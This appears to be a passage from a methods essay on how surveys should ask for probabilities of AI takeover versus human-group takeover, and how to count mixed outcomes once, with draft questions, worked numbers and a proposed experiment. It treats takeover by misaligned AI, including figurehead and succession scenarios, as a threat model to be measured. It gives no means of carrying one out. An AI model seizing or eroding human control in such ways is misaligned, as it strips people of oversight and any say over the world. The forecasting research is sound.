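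Mixed outcomes are easy to leave off a list of catastrophes. For the respondent in the earlier examples, leaving them off would lower the total from 25% to 18%. Dung's argument implies that an "other" category would restore the missing 7 points only if the respondent thought of mixed outcomes when filling it in, and the fault-tree experiments give reason to doubt that the respondent would.

His bounds correct only for missing stories. A forecaster who is too confident in alignment can get an "upper bound" below the real risk, and a vivid account of how oversight might succeed could lower the estimate. The lower bound can also fail if the stories of destruction overlap, as they do in the respondent's inclusive answers of 19% for AI takeover and 13% for human takeover.

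Dung's proposal avoids this overlap by counting each story of destruction only in futures where the earlier ones did not happen. Human takeover then adds 6 points to the 19% instead of 13, for a total of 25%. A forecaster who skips this step can still notice the overlap by separately estimating the chance of avoiding both takeovers. If that estimate is correct, the upper bound will be 25%, which is below the lower bound of 32%. Dung regards such a contradiction as proof that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

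## Ways to ask so that mixed outcomes are counted once

Contradictory bounds do not show which estimate is wrong. Survey designers can avoid the problem by deciding where mixed outcomes belong before they ask anyone for a number. There are at least five ways to do this, and all of them work better if the survey first defines a takeover without mentioning who carries it out. A draft:

> A *takeover* means that nearly everyone, against their wishes, permanently loses any say in how the world is run. It counts if the loss begins before the end of 2100, whoever rules afterwards.

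Under this wording, the succession counts as one takeover that begins the day the junta seizes power, even though the rulers change. A junta that falls to a popular revolt after ten years does not count as a takeover.

### A list with a cell for "both"

The simplest design adds a cell for mixed outcomes.

> Please divide 100% among these four outcomes.
>
> - A takeover in which misaligned AI systems hold power and no small human group ever does
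> - A takeover in which a small human group holds power and misaligned AI systems never do
> - A takeover in which both hold power, at the same time or one after the other
> - No takeover

The respondent from the earlier examples answers 12%, 6%, 7% and 75%. Readers can add the first three to get the total, 25%. They can also add the 7% to the 12% to get one inclusive answer, 19%, or to the 6% to get the other, 13%.

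People's probabilities may not add up to 100% even when the listed outcomes don't overlap. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case about a detainee who belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Their totals averaged 154% in one half of the sample and 177% in the other half, who had just learned a standard technique for comparing rival hypotheses, although chance could explain the difference. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee was friendly or hostile, their totals averaged 98% and 95%.

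An online form can show a running total and accept only answers that add up to 100%. Training may help too. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) found that 43 analysts gave more consistent probabilities after brief instruction in how to organise the information they had.

Researchers can also repair answers by moving them to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the nearest set that adds to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. In Mandel and colleagues' experiment, this repair cut the average error from 23 points to 15. But it cut the error of randomly generated answers by a similar proportion, from 33 points to 21, so most of the gain comes from removing the excess and depends little on what the analysts knew.

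When someone's answers don't add to 100%, the way they are corrected can change the total probability of a takeover. Suppose a respondent gives 16%, 10% and 10% for three takeover outcomes and 74% for the remaining outcome, which adds to 110%. Subtracting 2.5 points from each answer gives a takeover total of 28.5%, while reducing every answer in proportion gives 32.7%. Nobody can tell which is closer to what the respondent believes, so it is better to make respondents correct their own answers.

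### Two cells and a tie-break

A survey can drop the mixed cell if it tells respondents which side gets the mixed outcomes.

> Please divide 100% among AI takeover, human takeover and no takeover. If misaligned AI systems and a small group of people both hold power at some point, count the takeover only under the one that held power when everyone else irreversibly lost control.

The last clause could instead read "whichever holds power in the end" or "whichever was the main cause". To compare the rules, we can use an invented split of the respondent's 7% into 3 points for the figurehead, 3 for the succession and 1 for the partnership.

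| Tie-break | Figurehead | Succession | Partnership | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First irreversible loss of control | Human | Human | Undecided | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Who holds power in the end | AI | AI | Undecided | 18–19% | 6–7% |
| Main cause | Respondent decides | Respondent decides | Respondent decides | 12–19% | 6–13% |

The total is 25% in every row, so any of these rules prevents double counting and omission. The rules divide the total differently, and none is easy to apply.

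The rule about the first irreversible loss requires respondents to judge what would have happened without the newer AI systems. If people would have overthrown the junta within twenty years, the newer AI systems made the loss irreversible, and the succession moves to the AI column. The rule about who holds power in the end avoids this question, but it leaves the coup out of the count. A funder who works on preventing coups would see a figure of 6% or 7%, although takeovers that begin with a coup account for at least 12 percentage points.

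The main-cause rule leaves the most room for disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Someone who sees AI as a tool may name its user as the main cause, while someone who sees it as an agent may name the AI. Field did not ask about the causes of a takeover, so this is only a likely source of disagreement.

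*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how difficult it is to decide how far AI or people were responsible even for past incidents. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI contributed to an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did.

A survey can make the tie-break less contentious by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Martin sorts AI catastrophes by first asking whether each one results from a hostile takeover by unaligned AI. If the answer is no, he then asks whether humans go extinct, and then whether weapons killed them or a permanent social order ruined their future. Each outcome is counted only once, but the order of the questions determines which category the mixed outcomes fall into. If the first question covers every takeover in which misaligned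 AI holds power, the respondent's answers are 19% for AI and 6% for people. If it instead covers every takeover in which a small human group holds power, the answers are 12% for AI and 13% for people.

### Overlapping questions with the overlap measured

Researchers who want the inclusive figures can keep the overlapping questions and ask about the overlap as well.

A survey can ask four questions. How likely is a takeover in which misaligned AI systems hold power, with or without a small human group? How likely is a takeover in which a small human group holds power, with or without misaligned AI systems? How likely is a takeover in which both hold power, at the same time or in turn? How likely is a takeover of any kind?

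The answers are 19%, 13%, 7% and 25%, and they pass the addition check because 19 + 13 − 7 = 25. The third answer cannot exceed the smaller of the first two. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) states this limit, among others, in general form.

People often judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. One proposed explanation is that they read "bank teller" exclusively, as a bank teller who was not a feminist. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments that guarded against such misunderstandings, for example by listing "A", "A and B" and "A and not B" as separate options. The error rate fell from over 80% to between 10% and 50%, so exclusive readings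 may explain some of these mistakes, but not all.

The addition check can reveal an exclusive reading. The next table shows the answers the respondent would give if they overlooked the words "with or without".

| Reading | AI | Human | Both | Any | AI + human − both − any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions inclusive | 19% | 13% | 7% | 25% | 0 |
| Only the AI question inclusive | 19% | 6% | 7% | 25% | −7 |
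| Both questions exclusive | 12% | 6% | 7% | 25% | −14 |

Automatically correcting inconsistent answers would do harm here. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a method that finds the consistent forecasts closest to the ones people gave, measured by squared differences. Applied to the bottom row, it produces 15.5%, 9.5%, 3.5% and 21.5%. These answers are consistent, but they halve the probability of mixed outcomes and lower a total that was already right. The respondent had misread two questions, but the method treats the result as four small errors of judgment. It would be more useful to measure how much each person's answers conflict, using the method in Hess and Levine's *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024), and then ask the people with the largest conflicts what they meant.

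Random errors of memory, like the pull towards 50%, can raise all four answers without upsetting the check. Costello and Watts suggest that people estimate probabilities by recalling examples and sometimes misremember whether an example fits. If they get each example wrong with probability *d*, an event whose true probability is P will receive an average answer of

P + *d* − 2*d*P

When P is small, non-examples far outnumber examples, so more of them are mistaken for examples than the reverse, and the answer is too high. With *d* at 5%, the respondent's figure for mixed outcomes rises from 7% to 11.3%, but the four answers still pass the check. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that average answers came very close to satisfying the addition rule. Nobody has memories of AI takeovers to count, but Costello and Watts expect noise from other sources to have similar effects.

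One conditional question can replace the question about both.

> Suppose that a small human group takes over. How likely is it that misaligned AI systems also hold power, then or later?

The respondent answers 54%, because 7 is 54% of 13, and multiplying 13% by 54% gives back the 7%. With this version, the implied probability of a mixed outcome can't exceed the answer for human takeover, although it can still exceed the answer for AI takeover. Respondents also have to consider whether a successful coup is evidence that AI is obedient or makes it easier for disobedient AI to take control, which is the question that matters for the overlap.

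### The total first, then its division

The next design asks for the total before it mentions any kinds of takeover.

Researchers can count mixed outcomes once by first asking respondents how likely a takeover of any kind is. They can then ask respondents to suppose that one happens and to divide 100% among takeovers by misaligned AI systems alone, by a small human group alone, and by both.

The respondent answers 25%, then 48%, 24% and 28%. Multiplying each share by 25% gives the familiar 12%, 6% and 7%.

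Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the same arithmetic. They consider three outcomes that can overlap (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) and define the total as the chance that at least one occurs. They then split that total into cases that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and cases that do not. Because every future either includes such a catastrophe or doesn't, the two parts add up to the total whether or not their causes are independent. They also warn against combining estimates that rest on different conditions or time limits, so both questions in a survey need the same deadline and definition of takeover.

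Survey designers can borrow from existing questions that ask for a total probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used AI Impacts' broad question, but told respondents to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded and let them pick a range instead of typing a number. Stating the assumption is a good idea because people otherwise expect different amounts of regulation. Ranges are easier for a general audience but make the second step less precise. If a respondent's total is "20% to 30%", a 28% share for mixed outcomes could mean a probability anywhere from 5.6% to 8.4%.

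The number of cells distorts answers less in the two-step version. If equal shares get the 10% weight used earlier and the true total is 25%, a true 1% for mixed outcomes becomes 3.4% on the four-cell list and about 1.9% in the two-step version.

Respondents may also find it easier to compare how likely the outcomes are than to give each one a percentage. They could say, for example, that AI takeover alone is twice as likely as human takeover alone, and that a mixed outcome is slightly more likely than human takeover alone. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that recent research shows estimates derived from relative judgments have advantages over direct estimates.

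This design asks people to imagine a takeover that many of them consider very unlikely, and anyone who answers 0% to the first question has nothing to divide in the second. The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers reported results only for the second step. Multiplying the average total by the average mixed share can also misstate the average probability of mixed outcomes. If one person gives a total of 50% and a mixed share of 10%, and another gives 2% and 90%, their probabilities for mixed outcomes are 5% and 1.8%, which average 3.4%. Multiplying the averages gives 13%.

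### Questions about power instead of labels

A survey can avoid the words "AI takeover" and "human takeover" by asking about features of the world after a takeover. For example, most people can say whether a president could switch off his AI systems, even if they disagree about what to call the result. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how gradual delegation to AI could leave people with formal authority after they have lost effective influence. That is almost the figurehead case, and a question about formal power alone would miss the loss of influence.

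These are draft questions, with the answers of the same respondent and the same invented split of the 7%.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a takeover? | 25% |
| If a takeover happens, how likely is a small human group to hold formal power in the end? | 40% |
| If such a group holds formal power, how likely is it that any human could overrule the AI systems? | 60% |
| If the group holds formal power but no human could overrule the systems, how likely is the result to be what the rulers intended? | 25% |
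| If no human group holds formal power in the end, how likely is it that one ruled earlier in the takeover? | 20% |

Multiplying along each path gives the cells.

| Formal power in the end | Other features | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human group | A human could overrule the AI | Human takeover alone | 6% |
| Human group | No human could overrule it, and the rulers did not intend the result | Figurehead | 3% |
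| Human group | No human could overrule it, and the rulers intended the result | Partnership | 1% |
| No human group | A group ruled earlier | Succession | 3% |
| No human group | No group ruled earlier | AI takeover alone | 12% |

A reader who prefers another definition can regroup these rows without a new survey. The last question is needed because the succession and a plain AI takeover look the same once the junta is gone.

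The order and the "if" clauses also matter. If asked about each feature separately, the respondent would give 10% to a takeover that leaves a human group in formal power and 19% to one in which no human could overrule the AI. These answers overlap by 4 points, so adding them would count those 4 points twice. An analyst who assumed the two features were independent within takeovers would estimate the overlap at 7.6 points, almost double the true figure.

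People who model AI risk explicitly face the same difficulty. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees and influence diagrams to show how combinations of conditions could let an AI seize control from humanity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that current methods often analyse each route to harm separately, and recommends Bayesian networks for routes that overlap. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, much as each answer in the table depends on the one before. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelling the dependencies is laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45.

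Five questions would still misclassify some outcomes. A dictator might give his obedient AI systems permanent orders and then make it impossible for anyone, himself included, to change them. The table would classify this as a partnership, although the AI has no aims of its own. A chief executive might secretly run the world through AI while elected governments continue to meet. The table would count his rule as an AI takeover because he holds no formal power. More questions could fix both errors but would lengthen the survey.

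A small panel could handle mixed outcomes better than a mass survey, because a facilitator can notice when two experts mean different things by "overrule". But according to Jackson and colleagues, expert judgment usually needs a structured setting and an experienced facilitator, which takes time and money, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Some researchers hope to use language models as cheap stand-ins for experts. However, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that the consistency of the models' forecasts depended on the wording of the prompt and on which related events it grouped together, with strong evidence of inconsistency when the models judged one event at a time. Questions put to models would therefore still need careful design.

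### Do extra cells inflate the total?

One objection to a mixed cell is that people give takeovers more total probability when the list names more kinds of them. The most worrying evidence comes from two earlier experiments by Mandel, cited by Mandel and colleagues, in which students judged either the chance of terrorism in general or the separate chances of attacks by Al Qaeda and by others. The separate answers added up to 2.4 times the general one. Like the split between AI and human takeover, this one was by perpetrator. The same factor would turn a 25% chance of takeover into 60%.

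Requiring the list to add to 100% reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Respondents can then raise the probabilities of the takeover outcomes only by lowering "no takeover". A survey can ask some respondents for the total alone, and use the list only to divide that total among the outcomes.

A survey can also vary the list of outcomes at random and measure how far the list pulls answers toward equal shares. Suppose half the sample sees the four cells, three of which are takeovers, and the other half sees "no takeover" split into three kinds of future, so that three of six cells are takeovers. If respondents give equal shares a 10% weight, the first half reports a total of 30% and the second 27.5%. Dividing the 2.5-point difference in answers by the 25-point difference in the share of takeover cells gives the 10% weight, and removing its effect from either answer recovers the true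 25%. The calculation depends on the simple formula being right, and a difference of 2.5 points would be hard to detect in a small sample.

### Blame and borders

Grace's story of Bob and his AI strategist suggests that if a disaster needs both a reckless person and a misaligned machine, asking which of them caused it may be meaningless. This is a good argument against the main-cause rule but not against a mixed cell, which depends on who held power. If the machines end up in control, Bob's story counts as an AI takeover alone on the four-cell list.

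The mixed category still needs a precise definition, because a president may lose control of his AI systems on the day he takes office or after thirty years. A survey could say that a group holds power if, for at least one year after the takeover began, it could have stopped the AI systems from doing something important. The figurehead case would then count as a mixed outcome if the president had that ability for a year, and as an AI takeover alone otherwise. The term "small group" also needs a maximum size, since a nation of 300 million might subjugate everyone else.

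Any such limit is arbitrary, and some respondents will dislike it. But disagreement about borderline cases affects far less probability than disagreement about the whole mixed cell. If borderline cases that could move to AI takeover alone make up a quarter of the probability a respondent gives to mixed outcomes, the answer for AI takeover alone can vary from 12% to 13.75%, compared with 12% to 19% when the survey has neither a mixed cell nor a rule.

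### How large the overlap must be to matter

Even rare mixed outcomes can change which kind of takeover ranks as more likely. Suppose the respondent's inclusive answers are 19% for AI takeover and 13% for human takeover, with an overlap of 7%. If a survey assigns the mixed outcomes to human takeover only, the AI figure falls to 12% while the human figure stays at 13%, so the order reverses. This happens whenever the overlap is larger than the gap between the two inclusive answers, which here is 6 points.

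If both answers include the mixed outcomes, the probability of those outcomes cannot exceed the smaller answer. Counting them under only one danger therefore cannot reverse the ranking if the larger answer is more than twice the smaller. The ranking is safe for a forecaster who gives 35% and 10%, but for one who gives 10% to each, any overlap puts the danger it is counted under first. If the published answers exclude mixed outcomes, this limit does not apply, because the probability of those outcomes is additional to both answers.

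The error in a total equals the size of the overlap. An overlap of one percentage point hardly matters when the format of a question can change the answer by a large factor.

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models about the order of priorities may matter more for decisions than exact numbers. Survey organisers could give half their respondents one tie-break for mixed outcomes and half another. If AI takeover ranks first under both, they can report that ranking with some confidence without settling how mixed outcomes should be counted.

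### An experiment that would measure the error

Nobody knows how large the error that these designs prevent is in existing surveys, but a fairly simple experiment could measure it. A random half of the respondents would answer separate questions about AI takeover and human takeover, with no guidance on mixed outcomes, as in an ordinary survey. The other half would divide 100% among the four cells. Afterwards everyone would read descriptions of the figurehead, the succession and the partnership, and say whether each was an AI takeover, a human takeover, both or neither. The descriptions have to come last because they would remind people of futures they might otherwise forget.

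A limited search of preprints since 2024 found no experiment of this kind, though an older study or one published only in a journal may exist. AI Impacts randomly assigned different wordings of its extinction question but did not ask for the probability of human takeover. Mandel and colleagues compared separate answers with totals, but on a subject where the categories could not overlap.

| Sum of the separate answers, compared with the four-cell total | How most people classify the test futures | Likely explanation |
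|---|---|---|
| Higher by about the size of the mixed cell | Both | Double counting |
| Lower by about the size of the mixed cell | Neither | Omission |
| About the same | One or the other | Neither error |
| About the same | Some say both, others neither | Errors that cancel |
| Higher | One or the other | Inflation from asking about each danger separately |

For the respondent in the examples, the first three rows correspond to sums of 32%, 18% and 25% against a total of 25%. Real answers would be less tidy. With a 10% weight on equal shares, the four-cell total rises to 30%. If a sample counts every mixed outcome once, by reading only the AI question inclusively, its separate answers add to 32.5%, which looks like mild double counting. If a sample leaves out every mixed outcome, its answers add to 26.2%, so the shortfall that signals omission shrinks from 7 points to less than 4. Because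 the sums can mislead in these ways, the classification step is essential.

People who classify the figurehead case as "both" may also be more worried about AI in general, so their higher answers would not prove that their reading caused the difference. To test this, researchers could add two more randomly assigned groups, one told to use the inclusive reading and one told to use the exclusive reading. If people given no guidance answer like the inclusive group, they are probably double counting.

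The experiment would need a fair number of people because opinions about AI risk vary widely. My guess is that the sums have a standard deviation of about 25 points. In that case, detecting a 7-point difference would take about 200 people in each group, using the usual standards of an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,450 in each group, nearly as many as answered the whole 2023 AI Impacts survey.
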